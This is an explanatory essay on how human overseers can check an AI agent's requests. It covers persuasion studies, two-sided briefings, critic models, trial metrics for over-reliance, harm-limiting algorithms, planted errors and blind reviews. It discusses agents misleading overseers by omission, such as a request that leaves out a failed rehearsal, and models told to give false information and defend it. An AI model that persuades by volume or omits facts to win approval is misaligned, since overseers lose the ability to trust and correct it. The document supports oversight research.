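*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model can move people's opinions when it is instructed to persuade. In the experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed political questions with one of 19 models. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. Of the eight strategies tested, supplying many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, ahead of telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference.

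*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people skilled at persuasion. The models moved participants' opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

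The advantage seems to come from volume. The models replied almost instantly, wrote almost 300 words per reply, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to about 55 words per reply and a human writing speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

Persuasion depended little on whether the claims were true. Across the groups of people and models in the 2026 experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

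False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive either. In the 2025 experiments, one model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use invented information. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Models did tend to be less accurate when they supplied more information. When one version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

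An agent that asks permission to move a database hasn't been told to persuade anyone, and its overseer can check its facts, which people discussing politics online usually don't do. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent will mislead her. They do show that she can't rely on noticing when it happens, and that a long, informative reply may convince her simply because it contains so many points. Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but an overseer who approves the move the same afternoon decides before the effect has had that long to fade.

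### Hearing both cases

The most direct remedy is a two-sided briefing, in which the model makes the case for each option and not just for the one it prefers. Miller's evaluative AI has a similar aim. An overseer can arrange a briefing herself:

1. List the options. Include doing nothing, and at least one other way to achieve the goal.
2. Start a fresh conversation for each option, with the same records. Ask for the best case for that option in no more than 150 words, and for the record that supports each point.
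3. Read the cases in random order. Carro and colleagues avoided letting one debater reply to the other within a round, because in earlier work this biased judges towards the second speaker.
4. Find the points that would settle the matter if they were true, and check those first.

In the database example, the model should mention the three-hour rehearsal when it argues for waiting, and the larger disk when it argues for another solution. The disk might never have come up in a debate between "tonight" and "Sunday", because both options start from the premise that the database has to move. The word limit reduces how much length alone can persuade, though a short argument also leaves out more. Using separate conversations stops the model from adjusting one argument to fit the other.

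The briefing takes extra time and makes people more hesitant about good recommendations as well as bad ones. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, these effects roughly cancelled out. A briefing is therefore most useful when a mistake would do far more harm than a delay.

Asking for both cases can also create false balance, making them look equally good because they get equal space. Suppose the manager asks whether to delete last year's invoices to free up disk space. The model can fill 150 words with reasons to delete them, such as lower costs, faster searches and simpler backups. The case against needs only one sentence, saying that tax law requires the company to keep them. If she counts points or compares lengths, she will choose wrongly. It is better to give both cases the same maximum length and no minimum, so that a weak case can be short. She should also judge each point by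 how much it would matter if it were true.

### A second model as critic

Another model can read the agent's request and look for what is wrong or missing. The overseer then reads only the objections, which is quicker than reading a full briefing. But this model also needs the agent's records. If it has only the request, it can criticise the reasoning but cannot detect that there was a second rehearsal.

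The critic should preferably be a different model, because a copy of the agent is likely to overlook the same things. Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They set up panels of seven AI judges, gave some judges a true belief and others a false one, and had them read a debate and then discuss it. In panels made up of copies of one model, minority judges with a true belief gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

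A model told to find faults will usually produce some, whether or not they matter. An overseer who receives five objections to every request may start to reject good requests or stop reading the objections. She can ask the model to name only the objection most likely to change the decision, or to reply that it has none.

She should be more careful about letting a second model make the decision. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3's fell from 72% to 48%. Such methods also tend to fail more often as the supervised system gets stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between supervisor and system,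 but every method succeeded less often as the gap widened.

### A required list of omitted facts

An organisation can also require every request to include what the agent left out of its argument. The simplest version is a fixed form with a few headings, such as other options, earlier attempts and their results, who will lose access, and how to undo the action. In the database case, the agent would have to name both rehearsals on the form, so it could leave one out only by giving a false answer. That is an improvement because an engineer can catch a false answer by comparing the form with the log.

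An open request to "list anything you omitted" is weaker because the model still selects what goes on the list and can put the three-hour rehearsal after thirteen trivial details. The list of research points in the second study by Recchia and colleagues had a related weakness, since the model whose answer needed checking also chose what to check. Neither kind of list can contain the promise to the Australian customer, because the agent has no information about it. If the form is long, people will also fill it in and read it mechanically.

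### Going to outside sources

Records, tests and people that do not depend on the model protect best against omission, because the model did not choose what information they provide. They also take the most time. The freelancers spent about twenty minutes on each question and still became more confident in wrong answers, so how the overseer searches matters as much as where they search.

If she verifies the agent's request line by line, she will find that the disk is filling up, that traffic is low at two and that one rehearsal took forty minutes. Every check will succeed, and she will be more confident in a request that is still misleading. She would do better to write down first what would make the move a bad idea, such as a rehearsal that went badly or a cheaper way to get more space, and then look for that. The rehearsal log has only two entries, so an engineer looking for a bad one will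 see the three-hour run at once.

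## Measuring whether the conversation improves decisions

The freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them for twenty minutes each. An overseer's feeling that a conversation helped is therefore weak evidence that it did. To find out, an organisation has to compare the decisions people make with and without the conversation.

### A trial with four conditions

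The simplest good trial uses past cases for which somebody has already established the right answer. It compares four conditions:

- A person decides alone.
- The model's recommendation stands, and nobody reviews it.
- A person sees only the recommendation and then decides.
- A person sees the recommendation, questions the model about it and then decides.

Comparing people who question the model with people who see only its recommendation shows what the conversation adds. A comparison with people who work alone shows whether the model helps at all. The model without review gives the always-follow baseline, which is the result of accepting every recommendation unread. If people who question the model do worse than this baseline, the organisation gets fewer right answers with their review than without it.

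The organisers should assign people to conditions at random and have everyone answer twice, giving a probability each time. People who work with the model should give their first answer before they see its recommendation, and the software should hide that answer so that the model cannot repeat it back to them. People who work alone also need to answer twice, because a second look at a case can improve an answer by itself. Everett and colleagues could not separate this effect from the AI's help.

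The organisers also need a fixed record of what the model recommends. They can get this by asking it about each case directly before the trial and showing everyone the same recommendation. Otherwise the model may change its answer during a conversation, as it did in some that Recchia and colleagues read, and nobody can tell which answer the person followed.

If the model is right nine times in ten, a random sample of cases contains few mistakes for people to catch. Kruschel and colleagues took half of their practice cases from those the model predicted badly, which shows more about how people treat wrong advice. But this makes the model look worse than it is, so the organisers have to adjust overall accuracy to the real error rate. Unlike the bicycle trial, a trial of oversight should leave the chat available for the decisions that count.

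### What to calculate

Accuracy alone does not show how people used the advice. These measures do, and all of them need the first answer, the final answer, or both:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final decisions ÷ all decisions |
| Over-reliance | Wrong final decisions after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice |
| Under-reliance | Wrong final decisions after right advice ÷ all right advice |
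| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate) |
| Brier score | Average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
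| Time | Minutes per decision |

The formulas for over-reliance and under-reliance come from Ma and colleagues and apply to decisions with two options. Their over-reliance measure is weakened by including people who would have made the same mistake alone. RAIR and RSR, which He and colleagues used in the loan trial, avoid this by counting only cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed. But RSR is undefined for a person who never initially disagrees with wrong advice, because the calculation divides zero by zero. This happens easily when each person sees only three wrong recommendations, so it is safer to pool the cases of everyone in a group than to average one score per person.

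Weight of advice applies to estimates such as a percentage or a price. If the operations manager puts the chance of a smooth move at 40%, the agent says 80% and she settles on 50%, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 1 means she adopted the agent's figure, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The measure is erratic when the two estimates start close together. If she says 58%, the agent says 60% and she ends at 63%, the weight is 2.5, although she moved only five points. The median is therefore a better summary than the mean. Because weight of advice measures only how far people moved, the organisers should calculate it separately for good and bad advice.

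The Brier score shows whether people's confidence is justified. Someone who gives an option a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. People who are right 70% of the time average 0.21 if they always state 70%. If a persuasive conversation leads them to state 95% every time without making them right more often, their average worsens to 0.27. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both options, which doubles every score, so comparing studies requires knowing which version each one uses.

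### Two hundred decisions

An invented example shows why these measures matter. A person and a model each answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer right | 85 | 35 |
| Person's first answer wrong | 55 | 25 |

The person alone is right 120 times (60%), and the model 140 times (70%). Suppose the answer stays the same whenever they agree. This gives 85 right decisions and 25 wrong ones, so only the decisions in the 90 disagreements can change. Suppose also that the trial has three groups whose first answers follow this pattern. One sees only the model's recommendation, one chats freely with the model, and one has a structured conversation like the six-step one described earlier.

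| | Bare recommendation | Free chat | Structured talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (of 55) | 33 | 44 | 44 |
| Kept a right answer (of 35) | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Over-reliance | 77% | 88% | 65% |
| Under-reliance | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Right decisions (of 200) | 132 | 136 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 68% | 75% |

Free chat raised accuracy from 66% to 68%, but it didn't make people better at telling right advice from wrong. They would have got the same result by choosing at random whether to follow the model, at the same overall rate. With the bare recommendation, people switched in 33 of the 55 cases where the model was right and 21 of the 35 where it was wrong, or 60% of each. With free chat, they switched in 80% of each.

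The free chat made people defer to the model more, but it didn't make them better at telling when the model was right. Accuracy rose only because, when the two disagreed, the model was right more often than the person (55 against 35). Anything that makes people more deferential will therefore help a little, such as showing the recommendation in a larger font. Of these changes, getting people to accept every recommendation unread would help most, giving 70% accuracy.

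With the structured talk, people switched to right advice 80% of the time and to wrong advice 40%. The difference between these rates, which equals RAIR + RSR − 1, is a simple measure of discrimination. It is 0 for the bare recommendation and the free chat, and 0.4 for the structured talk. Perfect discrimination would score 1 and produce 175 right decisions, because the person and the model are both wrong in the other 25 cases.

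As with deliberation in the admissions trial, the benefit of the structured talk depends on how accurate the model is. If people kept accepting right and wrong advice at the rates observed, then once the model was right about 82% of the time, they would do no better than if they followed every recommendation. An organisation that changes its model therefore has to repeat the comparison.

### How many decisions a trial needs

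Small differences in accuracy take a surprising number of decisions to detect. For two groups with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of decisions in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 66% and 70%, the formula gives about 2,130 decisions per group. Detecting the two-point gain from free chat would take about 8,670 per group, while the nine-point gain from structured talk would take only about 400.

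The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, which they are not if each person makes several, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout. A common correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *r* is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With ten decisions each and an *r* of 0.1, the 2,130 decisions become about 4,050, so the trial needs about 405 people per group. They should not all see the same ten cases, or the result may depend on quirks of those ten. The loan trial had about 610 decisions in each group, all about the same ten applicants, so it could easily have missed a difference of two or three points in accuracy.

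Harm from deference can be easier to detect than a change in accuracy. In the worked example, free chat lowers RSR from 0.40 to 0.20. By the same formula, detecting that drop takes about 80 cases per group in which only the person is right. Such cases make up 35 in every 200, so a trial would need roughly 450 decisions per group, about a twentieth of what it would need to detect the chat's small benefit. If a trial reports only accuracy, its organisers could miss both effects and conclude that the chat changed nothing.

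### The price of an extra right decision

The benefit of conversation should be weighed against the time it takes. In the admissions trial, decisions made with deliberation were 7.4 percentage points more accurate than those made with ordinary explanations, or one extra right decision in every 13 or 14, but the median time per decision was 203 seconds longer. Dividing 203 seconds by 0.074 gives roughly 46 minutes per extra right decision.

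The figure is rough because it combines average accuracy with median time, and because the gain in accuracy is uncertain. Judging by the spread of scores that Ma and colleagues report, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 minutes to more than six hours. There was no significant gain in accuracy over people who worked alone.

Still, an estimate of the time required makes the decision about when to talk much more concrete. Forty-six minutes is reasonable if a wrong discount code would cost the shop €15,000, but far too long for a home page that anyone can rearrange. The organisation should also count the time an engineer spends on checks that the overseer requests, which may take longer than the conversation.

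### What earlier comparisons found

The largest published comparisons suggest that people who use AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

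The average hides large differences. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

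Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Their analysis did not test this idea, though it is plausible and fits the trial in which members of the public could not pick out the right diagnosis from a model's suggestions.

Decisions between fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19 that could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, so the results are relevant to oversight. However, few of the systems were language models that people could question. Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

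The successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the system will add new studies as they appear. The October 2026 run includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results, under 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI performed worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

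The two analyses share almost no studies and reach much the same conclusion, which makes it more credible. In the newer one, however, the agents may have missed studies or misread their designs, and the researchers did the human checks themselves, on only 30 papers at each stage. The few experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from the rest. The most useful finding for anyone planning a trial is that over 90% of the results cannot show whether the person's involvement improved on the AI's own answer, because those experiments did not test the AI alone.

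A person and an AI working together can still be worth using when they score below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case it makes sense to compare the combination with the person alone. The overseer may also know things the AI does not, such as the promise to the Australian customer. The newer analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

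A group can also show complementarity on average when no individual does, and *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) distinguishes the two. Suppose half the participants are right 50% of the time alone and half 80%, while the AI is right 70% of the time. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the group averages 75%. That beats both the average person alone (65%) and the AI (70%), yet no participant beats both her own solo accuracy and the AI's. The participants have learned whom to trust, which is useful, but no conversation has produced a better judgement. A trial can detect this by comparing the accuracy of each person's final answers with that of her first answers and the AI's.

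*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) made this comparison with AI advisers that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the confidence separated them, the more participants' advised decisions outperformed both their unaided decisions and the AI alone. An organisation that compares two models should therefore also test how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, even if the models are equally accurate.

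### Limits on harm while the system is in use

A trial measures what happened in a fixed set of cases. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, propose a way to limit two kinds of error as new cases arrive. In each round of the conversation, the person lists the answers she considers possible and writes a message, and the AI replies with a list and a message of its own. She stops when she likes, and the right answer comes out afterwards. The errors are:

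- Counterfactual harm, in which her list contains the right answer but the AI's list omits it.
- A complementarity failure, in which her final list lacks the right answer and the AI's list does too.

Users can change these definitions, for example by counting harm only if she had kept the right answer on her list for two rounds in a row.

The AI gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1, which is one minus the probability it assigns to that answer. It lists the answers that score no higher than a cut-off. One cut-off applies to answers the person has listed, and another to the rest. After each case, the algorithm adjusts the cut-off for listed answers:

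new cut-off = old cut-off + *η* × (*E* − *ε*), but never below 0.

Here *E* is 1 if the AI caused harm and 0 if it did not, *ε* is the share of harmful cases the user will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the steps. With a tolerance of 5% and an *η* of 0.1, each harmful case raises the cut-off by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless cases to reverse the increase from one harmful case. The other cut-off follows the same rule, with its own tolerance for complementarity failures.

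No score exceeds 1, so once the cut-off reaches 1 the AI repeats everything on her list and cannot cause this kind of harm. The cut-off can therefore never rise above 1 + *η*, which restricts how far the harmful cases can outrun the tolerance. Over *T* cases, this gives

share of harmful cases ≤ *ε* + (1 + *η*) ÷ (*η* × *T*).

With the same numbers, the limit is 10.5% after 200 cases and 6.1% after 1,000. The limit holds no matter how the person behaves or how poor the model is.

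The guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. The limit on harm is a share of all cases, not just those in which the person had the right answer. In the worked example she starts out right in 120 of the 200 cases, so ten harmful cases would be 5% of the total but 8% of the cases in which harm was possible. A 50% limit on complementarity failures would allow 100 of them, although she starts out wrong in only 80 cases, so it would offer no protection unless the conversation itself made her worse. The AI can also satisfy both limits by making its lists longer. Longer lists may be acceptable when there are fifty possible diagnoses, but for a yes-or-no decision a list containing both answers is useless. The guarantee covers only the AI's lists, so the person can still choose wrongly. The algorithm also cannot adjust unless somebody finds out the right answer.

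Noorani and colleagues tested whether the lists influence people. Fifty participants each saw 20 cluttered images for one second apiece and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind each image contained by naming three consecutive numbers. An AI working from a degraded image then showed its own list, and participants looked again for half a second and revised their guess. In one setting, people whose first guess included the right number dropped it in 35.3% of cases when the AI left it out and 5.1% when the AI included it. In another, people who had missed the right number added it in 35.8% of cases when the AI listed it and 6.4% when it did not.

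Some of these differences may exist because the AI and the person struggle with the same images. But people also abandoned right answers more often under the setting that allowed more harm, which suggests that the limits do affect decisions. Counting shapes is very different from deciding on a database move, where nobody can list all the possible answers in advance.

### When nobody knows the right answer

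Many decisions worth discussing can't be checked against a known right answer. The manager postponed the move from Thursday to Sunday, and even if it goes well, she won't know whether Thursday would have been fine. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A bad decision can also have a good result. For example, relying on an untested backup is a bad decision, even though most untested backups probably work.

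Random assignment gets around part of this problem. Suppose a company makes 400 significant server changes a year. It could choose half of them at random for a structured conversation, handle the rest as usual, and compare hours of downtime, lost orders and complaints. The company doesn't need to judge whether any single decision was right, because the two halves should differ only by chance and by the effect of the conversation. But serious failures are rare, so a year may produce too few to compare. The company should also decide beforehand which outcomes count, and include harm from delays, or the half with more postponements will look safer than it is.

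When outcomes take years to appear, researchers can measure how far people move from their initial leanings, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, although movement alone does not show better decisions. The measure is more informative if the trial randomly varies something that should not matter, such as which option the model presents first. If people's choices follow the order, they are responding to the presentation rather than the merits of the case.

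Process measures are another substitute. Jain (2025) argues in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* that accuracy and satisfaction reveal little about whether a person and an AI understand a problem the same way. He proposes measuring how often an expert overrides the AI and how much time and effort she spends checking it. Other tests would show whether the expert and the AI can predict each other's answers to a "what if" question, and whether the AI keeps a justified view when the expert states a wrong one. The manager could test her own understanding by predicting the result of a changed-case check before she runs it.

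This proposal has no data behind it, and Jain acknowledges that somebody still has to show that such measures are linked to better results. Override rates are particularly hard to interpret, because a rate of 2% could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading its requests. It helps to record something closer to the conversation's purpose, such as whether the overseer checked at least one fact outside the conversation, or whether the decision record includes the strongest reason against the chosen option.

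### Why satisfaction and trust ratings mislead

When there is no answer key, asking people whether the conversation helped can mislead. In the admissions trial, 43 of the 48 people who deliberated with the AI thought the discussion had led to more informed decisions, yet they were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. They also reported significantly lower satisfaction than people who worked alone, so even the subjective measures were inconsistent.

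Judging the two designs by trust ratings would have favoured the worse one. On a seven-point scale, people who deliberated with the AI rated its trustworthiness 4.5 on average, compared with 5.5 among people given ordinary explanations. The AI was wrong about half of the applicants, and the people who deliberated made better decisions. Ma and colleagues suspect that the discussion exposed more of the AI's flaws. A higher trust rating is an improvement only if the AI's advice is good enough to justify it.

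Confidence ratings can also mislead. People given ordinary explanations were significantly more confident in their decisions than people who worked alone (6.0 against 5.6), but no more accurate. A product team that chose its design by these ratings would probably pick a fluent assistant that raises few objections. The ratings can still help show whether people will tolerate a procedure, which matters because overseers tend to skip steps they dislike.

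### Checks in daily use

A trial shows how people behave for an hour or two while they know they are being studied. Their habits may change after six months of routine approvals, so an organisation also needs ongoing checks.

#### Planted errors

The organisation occasionally inserts a request with a known fault and records whether the overseer catches it. Anthropic did this in its test of Claude Code by changing one prompt to a dangerous command. A check on conversational oversight should also include subtler faults, such as a request that doesn't mention a failed rehearsal, because the conversation is supposed to reveal them. The software must block planted requests even if the overseer approves them. The overseer should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when.

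A manager who rejects every request will catch every planted error, so the organisation should compare each manager's rejection rate on planted errors with her rate on sound requests of the same kind. If a manager catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so it is fairer to pool results for a whole team than to judge her alone. Frequent planting also makes people more alert. That may be a benefit in itself, but it means the catch rate will fall if the planting stops.

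#### Blind second reviews

Planted errors test only for faults that somebody thought of. For a blind second review, the organisation picks past decisions at random and gives the original records to another qualified person, who makes her own decision without seeing the model's recommendation, the conversation or the first overseer's decision. The sample has to include approvals, because most unnoticed mistakes will be among them.

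If the two reviewers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 32% of cases, so their rate of disagreement is not an error rate. It is more useful to measure how often each agrees with the model. Suppose overseers who talk with the model agree with its recommendation 95% of the time, while blind reviewers of the same cases agree 75% of the time. The 20-point gap shows how much the model influences the overseers. To learn whether this influence is good or bad, a third person can investigate the cases where the overseer and the blind reviewer differ.

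These reviews take skilled people's time, and they work only if the records contain what the first overseer knew. If she never wrote down the promise to the Australian customer, the second reviewer will wrongly conclude that she should have approved the move.

The organisation should tell overseers what the checks find. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data from the 2024 comparison of people and AI. The results suggest that human–AI combinations do better when people receive explanations and also find out how their decisions turned out. The finding is a correlation across experiments, but giving feedback takes little extra work once the organisation has done the reviews.

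#### Signs in people's behaviour

Software can also record how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 participants completed three tasks with GPT-4: ranking items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model to give plausible false information in each task and to stand by it if anyone objected. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses.

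For the summary and the trip, over-reliance was the share of the planted errors that survived in the participant's work. For the ranking, it was how much worse she did with the model than without it. A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low over-reliance. They found five patterns:

| Task | More over-reliance | Less over-reliance |
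|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted long passages five or six times a minute without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Article and trip | No distinct pattern | Read the task carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Returned to the model's answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Article | Moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and phrases |
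| Ranking | Paused, questioned the model, then accepted its answer | No distinct pattern |

In the last pattern, which matters most for conversational oversight, participants noticed that something might be wrong, asked the model about it with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and believed the reply. One said of discussing the disagreement with the model that "it convinced me". These people would therefore have looked careful if overseers were judged by how many questions they ask. A better measure is how many checks an overseer makes outside the conversation, which Liu and colleagues think these participants failed to make.

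The pattern came from only nine people in one task, and the other patterns also appeared in only one or two tasks each. Some of the connection with copying is automatic, because anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes the errors in it. The 15-minute limit may have pushed people into shortcuts they would not take with more time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict who is over-relying.

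An organisation should therefore not use such signs to grade its overseers. It could use them to choose decisions for a blind second review, alongside those it picks at random. If the manager approves a database move two minutes after the request arrives, without opening the rehearsal log, someone else should probably review that decision.
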